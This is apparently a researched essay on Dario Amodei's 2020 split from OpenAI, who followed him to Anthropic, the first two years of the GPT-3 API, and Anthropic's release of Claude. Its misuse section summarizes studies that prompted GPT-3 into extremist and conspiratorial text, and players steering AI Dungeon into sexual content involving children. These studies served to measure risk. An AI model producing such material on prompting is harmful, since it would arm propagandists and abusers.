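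Altman had sensible reasons to refuse. According to iFeng, Amodei led the team that would have held the veto, so the decision would have rested largely with him. Neither iFeng nor Long mentions any criteria for using the veto, a time limit or a right of appeal. OpenAI needed income and had to be able to promise customers and investors that products would appear. The leadership already suspected Amodei of using safety to gain control, and the request for a veto would have looked to them like an open attempt to get it.

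Amodei could not rely on anything weaker if he believed that Altman broke his promises. Karen Hao argues in *Gods and Demons* that he saw Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear as a possible danger to humanity, not as the ordinary maneuvering of a Silicon Valley executive, because Altman might one day be in charge of an extremely powerful technology. A promise from Altman to be more careful would not have satisfied someone who believed this.

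One conceivable compromise was for the board, or a committee with members from both camps, to review major releases against written criteria. But a review can only stop the releases that executives submit to it, so this would still have required trust, as the history of OpenAI's later Deployment Safety Board shows. In his 2023 memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior lawyer at the company, had said about that board. The accusation concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he had heard the story from Murati, had never asked Kwon about it and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

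Accounts differ on whether the talks failed because of the veto. iFeng calls it the most important condition and writes that the negotiations broke down when OpenAI refused it. Long says more cautiously that the group began negotiating its exit once it was clear that Altman would not meet Amodei's demands. Both are summarizing the same article, so they do not confirm each other. Hagey and Jin don't mention a veto. Their version makes the final break look like a conflict over rank and a personal enmity, while iFeng's makes it look like a conflict over releases.

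The reports are compatible, because Amodei could have made all of these demands. In that case, Altman could have agreed to one, such as the veto or Brockman's dismissal, and still lost Amodei over another. OpenAI's refusal of one demand was enough to end the talks, but that demand may not have been the one that mattered most to Amodei.

### Market companies and public-good companies

During his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. As Hagey and Jin describe it, a market company tries to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. Amodei put OpenAI in this category. A public-good company would do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal company would be 75 percent public good and 25 percent market.

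In economics, a public good, such as a lighthouse, is something that people can use without using it up and that its producer cannot easily keep from those who haven't paid. Published safety research is an example. If one laboratory publishes a way to stop models from deceiving their users, every other laboratory can adopt it for free. The first laboratory earns nothing from the others, so a company that depends on sales will tend to do less of this research than the world needs. Amodei may have used the phrase more loosely, to mean work for the public's benefit, but the economic meaning explains why he would want a company that didn't depend mainly on products.

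Hagey and Jin do not report whether the percentages measured staff, money, computing power or priorities. If they measured staff, a company of 50 people, the size the founders initially had in mind for Anthropic, would have had about 12 working on products and 38 on everything else.

By December 2020, at least, Amodei wanted a quarter of the ideal company to be commercial, so he did not object to selling AI itself. He disagreed with OpenAI about how large the commercial part should be and whether it would take over the rest.

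OpenAI could have answered with its usual case for the API, that sales would pay for research. The 75/25 mix would also have been hard to fund. According to iFeng, Anthropic's founders estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion. A company that put only a quarter of its effort into products would need donors or very patient investors to pay for anything close to that. Amodei had seen OpenAI turn to Microsoft when it sought large sums in 2019.

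### The terms of "the divorce"

Daniela Amodei led the exit negotiations with the group's lawyers. The participants called the talks "the divorce", a name Hao uses for the whole split. Daniela's husband, Karnofsky, had served on OpenAI's board since 2017, but none of the accounts describes him as taking part in the talks.

OpenAI could not simply forbid the group to compete. California law makes most agreements of that kind void, so employees there can generally resign and start a rival. But each side could make the separation more difficult for the other, and each had something to trade. According to Long, they agreed on these terms:

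- The leavers had a few weeks in which they could recruit the OpenAI employees they wanted.
- After that, they would not poach OpenAI's staff for a year.
- They could take some internal research documents with them.
- Neither side would disparage the other in public.

The hiring terms gave OpenAI a date by which Anthropic's recruiting of its staff would end. Without them, Anthropic could have kept calling OpenAI's researchers throughout 2021, and managers would have had to plan the next model without knowing who would stay to build it. In return, OpenAI accepted that it would lose more people at once. iFeng describes the ban as covering active recruitment, which suggests that employees who approached Anthropic themselves may have been free to go. The short recruiting window also forced employees to choose within weeks between OpenAI, which had a product and Microsoft's backing, and Anthropic,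 which did not yet have an office.

The research documents probably saved the new company time. OpenAI had already published the scaling laws and a detailed paper on GPT-3, but papers usually leave out failed experiments and practical details, which take a lot of work to rediscover. Long does not list the documents or suggest that the group took GPT-3 itself. He writes that the group started with no data and no computers.

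Both sides had promised not to disparage each other, which makes the public record from that winter harder to interpret. Friendly statements from December 2020 are poor evidence that they parted as friends, and the early lack of complaints about the API is equally poor evidence that the API didn't matter.

### The December meeting

The staff heard the news at an all-company video meeting in December. According to Long's retelling of Roose's account, Altman opened the meeting as usual with an update on research, then gave the floor to Amodei, who calmly announced that he and six other leaders were resigning to found an organization focused on safety. Shocked emojis and exclamation marks filled the chat. People asked who would train GPT-4 and who their new manager would be.

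Jack Clark, the policy director, typed "I love you all" into the chat. The screens of all seven then went black as OpenAI removed them from the meeting, cancelled their email and Slack accounts and remotely locked their laptops.

iFeng treats the lockout as heartless, and it must have felt abrupt after years of working together. But many companies cut off access as soon as an employee leaves for a competitor, and these seven had known some of OpenAI's most valuable secrets. The two sides had also agreed on which documents the leavers could keep, and OpenAI could enforce that limit only by closing their accounts. The lockout is therefore weak evidence of hostility on OpenAI's part.

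A few hours later the seven held their first video call as a separate group. They raised their glasses and, according to Long, laughed more than they had in months. They had wanted to call the company Sparrow Systems, after a fable in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about sparrows who go looking for an owl to help them before working out how to control one. Someone else already owned the web address, so they settled on Anthropic.

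### OpenAI's announcement

OpenAI announced Amodei's departure on 29 December, in a post that also reviewed its year. It credited him with "tremendous contributions" and wrote that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project, which they said would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". Altman thanked him and said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship" for years to come. OpenAI also quoted Amodei's farewell at the staff meeting, in which he thanked Altman and said they shared the goal of safe AGI for the benefit of humanity.

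The line about product development is the earliest public evidence that commercialization had something to do with the split, and it fits the memo on market and public-good companies well. But OpenAI was reporting what the leavers had told it about their plans, qualified with "probably", and was not explaining why they had resigned. A group can plan to do more research for many reasons, including that it has nothing to sell yet. Products versus research was also the easiest of the two sides' differences to describe politely. OpenAI did not mention the conditions Amodei had set for staying or his objections to Altman and Brockman, and was unlikely to do so under the non-disparagement agreement.

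In the same post, OpenAI announced that Mira Murati would become senior vice president of research, product and partnerships. It cited her leadership of the API's rollout and said it wanted to integrate research, product and safety more closely. Altman called making AI safer a company-wide priority and "a key part of Mira's new role". Murati said OpenAI would gain experience with safe deployment by using its models carefully in products. She said it would also keep publishing research on the effects of AI, independent of its immediate product goals.

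This was nearly the opposite of what Amodei had asked for. He had wanted a safety team that was independent of the people selling products and could overrule them. OpenAI instead gave one executive responsibility for all three. There is a good argument for this arrangement, because researchers who work with a product team from the beginning can fix problems while the design is still easy to change, whereas a team that only says yes or no at the end tends to hear about them late. The drawback is that the same executive has to deliver a product and decide whether it is safe enough. Daniela Amodei had clashed with Murati over safety several times, according to iFeng, and by January people on Murati's side were running OpenAI's research.

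## Which colleagues left, which stayed, and the reasons they gave

Most of the people who followed Dario Amodei out of OpenAI had built GPT-3 with him. If they left because of the decision to sell the model, one would expect the people who had studied its dangers to be the most likely to leave, and those who left to give the sale as a reason.

### The founders and the early employees

Accounts of Anthropic's founding name up to six founders besides Dario and Daniela Amodei. Five of them co-wrote the GPT-3 paper (Brown et al.), which lists each author's contributions. Fortune (2026) describes the career of the sixth, Chris Olah.

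| Founder | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Jack Clark | Policy director; led the paper's analysis of GPT-3's effects on society |
| Jared Kaplan | Physics professor at Johns Hopkins University; predicted with McCandlish that a giant language model would keep improving |
| Sam McCandlish | Led the analysis of how GPT-3's performance changed with size |
| Tom Brown | Helped build the software for training GPT-3 and ran training experiments |
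| Ben Mann | Did the same work as Brown; prepared the training data with Alec Radford |
| Chris Olah | Led research on interpretability from 2018 to 2020 |

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. At Google, Olah had helped build tools for visualizing this when most researchers cared more about making AI powerful. Of the six, he had the least to do with GPT-3 or its sale.

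Accounts differ on how many people left. OpenAI wrote in December 2020 that Dario Amodei was planning his project with "a handful" of colleagues. In a 2024 conversation at the venture capital firm Lightspeed, Daniela Amodei spoke of "my brother and our five co-founders", meaning Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Olah, which makes seven founders including her. Some accounts also call Mann a founder, which makes eight.

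The total reaches nearly a dozen only if it includes early employees as well as founders. In the weeks after the announcement, users of an online forum pieced together a list in a thread called *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. It included all the founders except Kaplan, plus Tom Henighan, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell, who went on to work at Anthropic. Adding Kaplan makes 11 people. The thread also mentioned Jacob Jackson, but he left for a project of his own. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, counts 15, but this includes everyone who "eventually left" OpenAI for Anthropic, with no cutoff date.

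Eight of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors were in this group of 11: Dario Amodei, Brown, Mann, Kaplan, McCandlish, Clark, Henighan and Askell. This count comes from checking every name on the paper's title page against the founders and the forum's list. The forum users relied on LinkedIn profiles to date some of the departures, and put the last one, Askell's, in February 2021. They did not record when each person started at Anthropic, so the count assumes that Henighan and Askell went there within the year.

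None of the other 23 authors is on either list, but some may have taken jobs elsewhere or moved to Anthropic later. Ilya Sutskever stayed at OpenAI. The company already had around 100 employees in early 2019, so the 11 were probably no more than a tenth of the staff. People who had worked on GPT-3 were much more likely than their colleagues to leave with Amodei.

### The founders' own explanations

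In December 2024 Anthropic published *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among its seven founders. A transcript of it does not name the speakers, but several can be identified by the careers they describe.

Kaplan, recognizable as the physics professor, gave one of the clearest explanations. He was convinced that AI's impact was growing very steeply, and he thought that working on it required capital he would not have as a professor. He also "wanted to work with people that I trusted" to build an institution that would make AI go well. He said he would never recommend founding a company, which he saw only as a means to an end. His concern was safety in a broad sense, and he mentioned neither the API nor any decision OpenAI had made.

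Another founder, evidently not one of the Amodeis, had not wanted to leave. He had joined OpenAI because it was a nonprofit where he could focus on safety, but over time it became a worse fit. He trusted Dario and Daniela's judgment about leaving, but was not sure the world would be better off with another AI laboratory. Once they had left, he argued for a long time that they should set up a nonprofit and do only safety research. He agreed to a company because he came to think the practical constraints required one.

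This is unusually good evidence, since a founder gains little by admitting that he doubted the whole project. His change of mind about OpenAI is consistent with an objection to its commercial turn. Daniela Amodei also recalled that OpenAI's nonprofit status was part of what attracted her. But the reluctant founder did not say which decisions made OpenAI a worse fit. The creation of the capped-profit company and the Microsoft deal would explain his unease at least as well as the API.

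One founder did bring up GPT-3. He recalled that all of the founders had worked on it or come into contact with it, and that in 2020 they could see what was coming. He said that if they did not do something together soon, they would reach "the point of no return" and lose any ability to change their environment. He may have been thinking partly of the API, which had just shown that such models could make money. But he mentioned the scaling laws alongside GPT-3, and his argument would have applied even if OpenAI had not released the model, because its abilities alone showed how quickly AI was advancing.

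Brown, Clark and Olah told the others more about how they had entered the field than about why they left OpenAI. Brown had worked at start-ups and wanted to help with AI safety, but worried he was not good enough at math. He took about six months to decide, and joined after people at OpenAI told him he could contribute as an engineer. Clark left journalism in 2016, when acquaintances wrote to tell him he was making the worst mistake of his life.

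Olah met Dario Amodei and Kaplan when he was 19, and later sat next to Amodei at Google. He and Amodei helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* there, and Olah talked to about 20 Google Brain researchers to build support for publishing it. He now thinks the paper did not pick quite the right problems but helped persuade other researchers to take safety seriously. He and Amodei had been campaigning for AI safety together for four years before OpenAI sold anything.

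McCandlish is harder to pick out, and Mann did not take part. In the parts where the founders discuss their reasons, nobody says that they left because OpenAI had started selling GPT-3. That omission is weak evidence, because both sides had promised not to disparage each other and the founders were speaking in a video made to present their company well. They also had a financial interest in its reputation. According to TMTPost's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手* (2026), each of the seven held shares worth more than $20 billion when Anthropic went public that November, although they had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

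The agreement still allowed hints, and those in the conversation are mostly about how a company works. One founder said a company is dysfunctional when staff believe other departments are trying to undermine them, or when some departments do damage that others try to repair. Another recommended making fewer promises and keeping more of them. Neither mentioned OpenAI, but both remarks resemble the safety group's complaints about the company. A third founder warned against using the word "safety" to derail a decision in either direction, which is close to what other employees had said about Amodei himself.

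The group also seems to have expected OpenAI to keep releasing its models. After GPT-3 was finished, Daniela Amodei asked her colleagues whether they had heard of "trust and safety", the everyday work of stopping customers from abusing a product, which she had managed at Stripe. She thought OpenAI should get practice at it before the stakes rose, and the company would have had little use for that practice if it kept its models private.

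### Paul Christiano and the safety researchers at OpenAI

Paul Christiano, who had worked with Amodei to develop the method of training AI on human preferences, announced his departure within weeks of the others. People outside OpenAI took it for part of the same event. A passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten, preserved in the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Chris Olah*, reported that most of OpenAI's top alignment researchers had left "en masse for poorly-understood reasons", and named Amodei, Olah, Clark and Christiano.

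But Christiano did not go to Anthropic. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. A research nonprofit would have suited someone who objected mainly to selling AI, but it would have equally suited someone who wanted to choose his own research problems. He later defended building large models early, which does not suggest that he was horrified by OpenAI's pace. He also stayed on good terms with Anthropic's founders, and in 2022 he and one of them worked out the first ideas for the company's safety policy. His departure should not count as evidence that he opposed the API or sided with Amodei in the quarrel with Altman.

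After Christiano's announcement, one forum user wondered what alignment research was left at OpenAI. Another answered that Jan Leike had recently joined and would lead the alignment team. When Leike took the job, the API had been running for months and OpenAI had just lost many of its best-known safety researchers, so he must have thought he could do useful safety work at a company that sold access to its models, though he may still have disliked how it did so. He resigned in 2024, after more than three years at OpenAI, with a complaint much like that of Amodei's group. He accused the company of neglecting safety and giving his team too few resources, and then went to Anthropic.

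John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, also stayed until 2024. He then joined Anthropic, where he worked on alignment, and left after five months for a start-up founded by Mira Murati, the executive who had overseen the API's launch. He thus worked for people on both sides of the dispute over commercializing GPT-3. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, reported that his reason for leaving Anthropic so soon was unclear.

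Sutskever had the strongest personal reasons to stay. Amodei had directed research alongside him and had tried to keep him from running OpenAI, so Amodei's departure removed a rival. Sutskever was also an early advocate of scaling, according to the GPT-3 paper's list of contributions. He continued to share the leavers' concern about safety, and he later came to share their view of Altman, whom he distrusted enough by 2023 to try to have him removed, but he evidently did not want to follow Amodei.

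There were others like these three. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated in August 2024 that nearly half the company's staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left in the previous several months. So OpenAI must have kept or hired many such people after 2020. Miles Brundage, Clark's co-author on the GPT-2 report, also stayed until 2024.

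### Who left, by the work they had done on GPT-3

The table uses the GPT-3 paper's contribution list to roughly compare the people who had examined the dangers of release with those who had done other work, counting each author once. The first group includes Askell and Girish Sastry, who tested whether people could recognize machine-written news, and Ariel Herbert-Voss, who analyzed malicious uses.

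| Main work on the GPT-3 paper | Authors | Went to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring and predicting the effects of scale | 3 | 3 |
| Running the training experiments | 4 | 3 |
| Misuse, bias and tests with human readers | 6 | 2 |
| Running OpenAI's computer clusters | 6 | 0 |
| Other work | 12 | 0 |

Clark's group of six analysts had spent months cataloguing how GPT-3 could do harm and knew the risks best, but only two of them, Clark and Askell, went to Anthropic. All three scaling researchers went, and so did everyone who had run the training experiments except Nick Ryder. If the API had been the only reason for the departures, the analysts should have left at or near the highest rate of any group.

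These groups are so small that one or two different decisions would change the pattern, and people's jobs are an imperfect guide to their opinions. According to the founders, the scaling research began as part of the safety team that Amodei had started at OpenAI, because they thought forecasts of AI's progress would make others take safety seriously. Kaplan and McCandlish may have worried about the API as much as Clark did, and may also have felt more responsible for what customers did with GPT-3 because they had helped create it.

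The argument over release is a plausible reason for Clark's departure. He had helped manage the staged release of GPT-2, led the research on how people might misuse GPT-3, and kept Kanye West out of the private beta. It is a less plausible reason for Olah's, and it does not explain why the founders set up a company that would sell AI, even though at least one of them objected. A general concern for safety does not explain who left either, because Sutskever, Schulman and Brundage shared it and stayed, and Leike arrived just as the others were leaving.

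Most of the people who left had worked closely with Amodei, and several had known him for years. One founder recalled another describing "a good bubble" inside OpenAI and hoping to bring Brown back into it from Google. Brown came back, and the same group carried out GPT-2's staged release and produced the scaling laws and GPT-3. Trust in Amodei would explain why the reluctant founder went along with a plan he doubted, and why safety researchers outside the group did not join it.

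The list of people who left partly reflects whom the founders wanted. They had discussed in their secret channel which researchers to bring, and to train large models, the new company needed people who could predict how a model would improve with size and people who could run the training. An engineer who had managed a cluster, or an analyst who had studied bias, might have been just as angry about the API but never received an offer. The list is therefore better evidence of whom Amodei trusted and needed than of how many people at OpenAI objected to selling GPT-3.

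## What the first two years of the API showed

GPT-3 had been on sale for six months when Amodei's group left OpenAI. By the middle of 2022, outside researchers had tested it as a propaganda tool, one of OpenAI's showcase customers had caused a scandal, and other companies had built models of the same size. Many of the predictions people made in 2020 can be checked against these events, which all preceded OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

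### GPT-3 as a propaganda tool

McGuffie and Newhouse, two researchers at the Middlebury Institute, got access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's academic program. The institute had trained GPT-2 on extremist writing in 2019, and in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) they found the new model much easier to misuse. The institute had needed a large collection of mass shooters' manifestos and 10 to 12 hours of training to make GPT-2 imitate them, and the resulting model could write only in that style. With GPT-3, the researchers typed a few examples into the prompt. They published only text from the first or second attempt at each prompt, to avoid picking the best results.

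In one test, researchers asked GPT-3 about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory built on anonymous internet posts. With no examples in the prompt, it answered neutrally that there was no evidence that whoever wrote the posts was a military intelligence official. When the researchers began the prompt with three questions and conspiratorial answers, GPT-3 answered yes to the same question. It also continued threads from a neo-Nazi forum in several voices and wrote anti-Semitic comments in Russian from English instructions.

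McGuffie and Newhouse themselves judged the texts, using criteria from research on radicalization, and recommended a survey to find out whether readers would believe what the texts said. They called OpenAI's safeguards strong and thought the greater risk came from copycat models that had none. Their study therefore supported the safety group's fears about what GPT-3 could do, but also OpenAI's decision to keep the model on its own servers.

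In May 2021, after six months of experiments, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a broader study, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, which tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 did best at writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, and needed little human help. A person who wrote the prompts and chose among the results could also use it to produce, within minutes, credible messages aimed at particular religious or racial groups.

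CSET also tested GPT-3's political messages on 1,171 Americans, who found them at least somewhat convincing 63 percent of the time, according to IFLScience's *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*. After people read five messages against sanctions on China, which the researchers had selected from GPT-3's output, the share opposed to sanctions doubled. The survey did not establish whether the change lasted or whether people would have noticed the messages in a crowded news feed. *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reported a later experiment in which people who read GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuaded as people who read real propaganda from Iran or Russia.

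The Next Web's *GPT-3’s ability to ‘write disinformation’ is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) objected that press coverage of the CSET study had treated a possible use of GPT-3 as one already happening. CSET itself had claimed only to show the "plausibility—but not inevitability" of automated disinformation. It also thought that China and Russia could probably train and run such a system themselves. If so, keeping GPT-3 off the market would mainly have hindered smaller propagandists, whom OpenAI could also try to exclude by vetting its customers.

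### AI Dungeon

The worst known misuse of GPT-3 in this period came from an approved customer. Latitude, a Utah start-up, ran AI Dungeon, a game in which players typed what their character did and a language model wrote what happened next. The game began with GPT-2 in December 2019 and added GPT-3 in July 2020. OpenAI used the game in its marketing. It exempted Latitude from the filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content that it required most customers to use, according to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

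OpenAI said that in April 2021 a new monitoring system revealed that some AI Dungeon players were getting the game to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI demanded immediate action. "This is not the future for AI that any of us want," Altman said. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* gives Latitude's different account, in which the company learned of the problem early that year from stories players had published and approached OpenAI. On either account, GPT-3 had been running the game for at least six months by then. WIRED found that players had been posting warnings online since the game's first months, so OpenAI could have learned of the danger before it gave Latitude the stronger model.

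Latitude says OpenAI made it choose between building its own filters in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked sex between adults and fantasy violence. Latitude turned on a hurried filter on 26 April without telling its players. The filter flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", an algorithm wrongly banned some players, and staff read flagged private stories. Players revolted. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, the two companies agreed in August on a compromise in which Latitude would send requests that set off OpenAI's filter to its own models instead of blocking them.

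The game's model also produced some of the material, and some players lost their accounts over text they had not written. Latitude admitted that the stories it had used to fine-tune the model contained unsafe content, and says it later found such content in OpenAI's underlying model too.

Nobody published how many stories involved children. One player exploited a security flaw to download stories from four days in April and found words suggesting explicit sex in 31 percent of a sample of 188,000. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team at the time, cites a similar figure in a New York Times essay republished as DT Next's *Moral hazard*. He writes that OpenAI banned all erotic uses after months of debate, because it worried about users' emotional attachment to chatbots and lacked the tools to manage the risk. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would allow erotica for verified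 adults, then dropped the plan in March 2026, as Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reported.

OpenAI had argued that an API was safer than publishing the model because the company could act against misuse. In this case it did, forcing AI Dungeon, a game with more than 20,000 daily players, to change its rules within weeks. But OpenAI had weakened its own safeguards for a customer it was promoting, and it could not control where the players went next. Utah Business' *Latitude Games’ AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* describes how thousands of them turned to NovelAI, a new service built on GPT-Neo, a smaller model that anyone could download.

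### OpenAI's review of its own record

In March 2022, OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, by Adler, Miles Brundage, Jan Leike and five others. *Lessons learned* said that OpenAI had at first prepared for the misuse that research had led it to expect, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a related model that wrote computer code. OpenAI had since "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" with a much wider range of purposes. Some promoted dubious medical products and others acted out racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not foreseen these uses or not expected them to be so common.

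The mistaken forecast had affected OpenAI's rules. The company had limited the length of GPT-3's output because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. When it let a few customers generate longer texts, it found the limits had made little difference to how often people broke its policies. The team came to think that short posts, which could make misleading material look popular, might be the greater danger.

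OpenAI's executives had predicted in 2020 that customers would teach the company how to release models safely, and this is a good example. But OpenAI learned this lesson from a pilot study, which did not require a commercial product. AI Dungeon is a better argument for a real launch, because it took thousands of players to reveal the problem.

OpenAI admitted in the review that it had first thought of GPT-3 as "an internal research artifact" and so had not filtered toxic text out of the training data as aggressively as it might have. This supports the people who had wanted to wait, because cleaner data would have been a concrete reason for a delay. However, using cleaner data would have meant training GPT-3 again, which OpenAI could not afford.

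The review also describes a result that supported the idea that safety and product work belong together. Customers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' intentions, to the original. OpenAI had developed InstructGPT as research on long-term alignment, using the method of learning from human preferences that Amodei and Paul Christiano had helped create. Adler and his colleagues acknowledged that safety and profit would not always coincide, since stronger systems may take longer to test.

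This review gives little basis for judging how well the safeguards worked. The "hundreds of actors" could have been most of the people misusing GPT-3 or a small fraction of them, and OpenAI did not give the number of users, the period or the amount of harmful text it had missed. It said it was exploring ways to share statistics on incidents. The review claimed that OpenAI's approach had reduced harm compared with a more hands-off one, but gave no measurements to support this. It also did not mention AI Dungeon. Several of the people who wrote it had helped run the policies they were assessing. Adler later argued that the public deserved more than OpenAI's assurances about the mental health risks of ChatGPT, and that the company should publish regular data on them.

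Still, neither the review nor the outside studies documented a large influence campaign that used GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper's forecast of low immediate danger appeared correct for disinformation, but it left out the kind of abuse that occurred in AI Dungeon. The safety group's reported fear that GPT-3 might rewrite itself did not come true, and GPT-3 was too weak to test the more modest worry about later models building their successors.

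### The end of the waiting list

At first, applicants for API access had to fill in a form about their background and reasons for applying, and OpenAI admitted them in batches. By March 2021, tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 applications, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. On 18 November 2021, OpenAI abolished the waiting list, allowing anyone in a supported country to sign up with an email address and start experimenting.

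OpenAI (2021) said that better safeguards had made this possible, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions more reliably. It still reviewed each application before public release, a requirement it relaxed in October 2022. It also published a list of forbidden content, including sexual material, political campaigning, spam and malware. OpenAI now relied less on knowing who its customers were and more on monitoring how they used the API.

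There was a reasonable case for the change. Vetting had not prevented the trouble with AI Dungeon, and a form could not reveal what a game's players would type. Some critics thought restricting access had never achieved much. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers building an open alternative to GPT-3, compared the practice to "security theatre" in *Why Release a Large Language Model*, because a large company could restrict its model at almost no cost and claim to have made the world safer.

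However, spammers could now start using the API before anyone at OpenAI had reviewed them, and the company relied more on filters it knew were imperfect. It had banned all adult content because its system could not reliably distinguish harmful material from acceptable material.

OpenAI relaxed its control over access, which fits Amodei's 2019 warning about commercial pressure, but it tightened its content rules. The announcement did not include misuse rates from before or after the change. Those rates might have shown whether the safeguards justified relaxing access.

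The API's sales were probably small at first. If all 300 applications had been on the $400 monthly plan, they would have brought in about $1.4 million a year. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing to develop GPT-3, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, though the figure could be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million. Large customers negotiated their own prices and may have paid much more than $400 a month. But the API probably didn't come close to paying for OpenAI's research in its first year, even though funding that research had been one of the main arguments for launching it.

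### The models that followed

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Date | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | Built December 2020, announced December 2021 | DeepMind only |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | 6 billion | June 2021 | Anyone could download it |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up | 178 billion | August 2021 | Customers, through an API |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | February 2022 | Anyone could download it |
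| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | May 2022 | Researchers Meta had approved |

The length of OpenAI's lead depends on whether GPT-3 is compared with other labs' private models, commercial products or models that researchers could run themselves. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, in the same month that Amodei resigned, but kept it secret for a year. Customers could not get a model of GPT-3's size from another company until Jurassic-1 came out, 14 months after OpenAI launched its API. Researchers waited longer for one they could examine on their own machines. EleutherAI had formed in July 2020 to reproduce GPT-3, but its largest model was about a ninth of the size. Meta was the first to succeed, after 23 months. Training a model of that size had become much cheaper by then. Rethink Priorities estimates that Meta's final training run cost $1.7 million, compared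 with $12 million for GPT-3.

Keeping the model's parameters private therefore delayed free access to an equivalent by almost two years. That delay supports choosing an API over publication. Once anyone could download such a model, OpenAI's rules no longer mattered to a determined propagandist. Cottier estimated that generating as much text as 1 percent of all tweets for a year with BLOOM, an open model from 2022, would cost about $160,000 in computing and $250,000 in labor. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) still listed as unknown whether propagandists would do better to build specialized models than to use general ones.

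It is less clear that holding back the API would have preserved a lead over other laboratories. In Cottier's view, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power, but had not recognized how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. OpenAI had published the evidence for both in its papers of January and May 2020. EleutherAI claimed that more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3's release "was done the moment the paper was published". That number is rhetoric, and the group was defending its own plan to give a model away, but Cottier's findings support its general point. He estimates in *Publication decisions for large language models* that withholding the training code delayed OPT-175B by only two weeks.

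The prediction that competitors would soon catch up was largely right. Hao claims that other companies did not put vast sums into scaling until ChatGPT, but this is compatible with the prediction because competitors' early models cost millions of dollars, not billions. The safety group's fear that publicity would encourage a race also has some support, since Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor that sped up similar models. But he does not separate the effect of the paper from the effect of the stories, jokes and code that API users were sharing online. AI21 might have started later, or not at all, if OpenAI had not shown that people would pay for GPT-3.

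Cottier thinks that if OpenAI had published neither the scaling laws nor the GPT-3 paper, someone else would have taken about six months to discover the scaling laws or build a model as capable, with a plausible range of one to 18 months. He believes OpenAI had already delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months, partly to postpone wide access to such a powerful model.

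## How Anthropic released its own models, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 the people who had quarreled with Altman over GPT-3 began to make release decisions themselves. They planned Anthropic as a research laboratory of about 50 people. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* describes a first funding round of $124 million in May 2021, led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The round's stated purpose was to develop AI that people could better understand and control. When Anthropic raised another $580 million in April 2022, it had about 40 employees and no product.

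Anthropic is now about a hundred times larger than its founders planned. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, reports about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and revenue of $35 billion over the previous 12 months.

### The first Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its language model, in the spring of 2022 but did not release it. That November OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a descendant of GPT-3. In March 2023 Anthropic began selling Claude as an assistant for writing, summarizing, answering questions and coding. Its early partners included Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo.

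Anthropic explained both decisions that March in a public statement of its views on AI safety. It said it did not want to speed up AI progress, so it was careful about demonstrating new abilities and had used Claude for safety research before offering it to the public. It had started releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is the closest test of what the founders would have done with GPT-3. Anthropic's wording implies that Claude was ahead of anything the public could use that spring, as GPT-3 had been two years earlier. OpenAI announced its API within weeks of describing GPT-3, while Anthropic waited about a year to release Claude and did so only after a rival had gone first. Anthropic's reason for waiting also matches a fear that later accounts attribute to the safety group in 2020, that publicity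 would set off a race.

But Anthropic had less to lose by waiting than OpenAI would have had. It had just raised $580 million, and its 40 researchers could not easily have run a large commercial service. It published its explanation only after ChatGPT had made the decision look either principled or mistaken, and outsiders could not check how good the unreleased model was.

Critics point out that Anthropic's restraint ended as soon as a competitor released a model. A company that refuses to go first but follows within months does little to slow a race, because the leader still has a close competitor. Some critics within the AI safety movement think the founders had been speeding up AI all along, first by building GPT-3 and then by starting a rival to OpenAI. Anthropic's defenders can answer that ChatGPT had already shown what such models could do, so keeping Claude private longer would have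 prevented very little.

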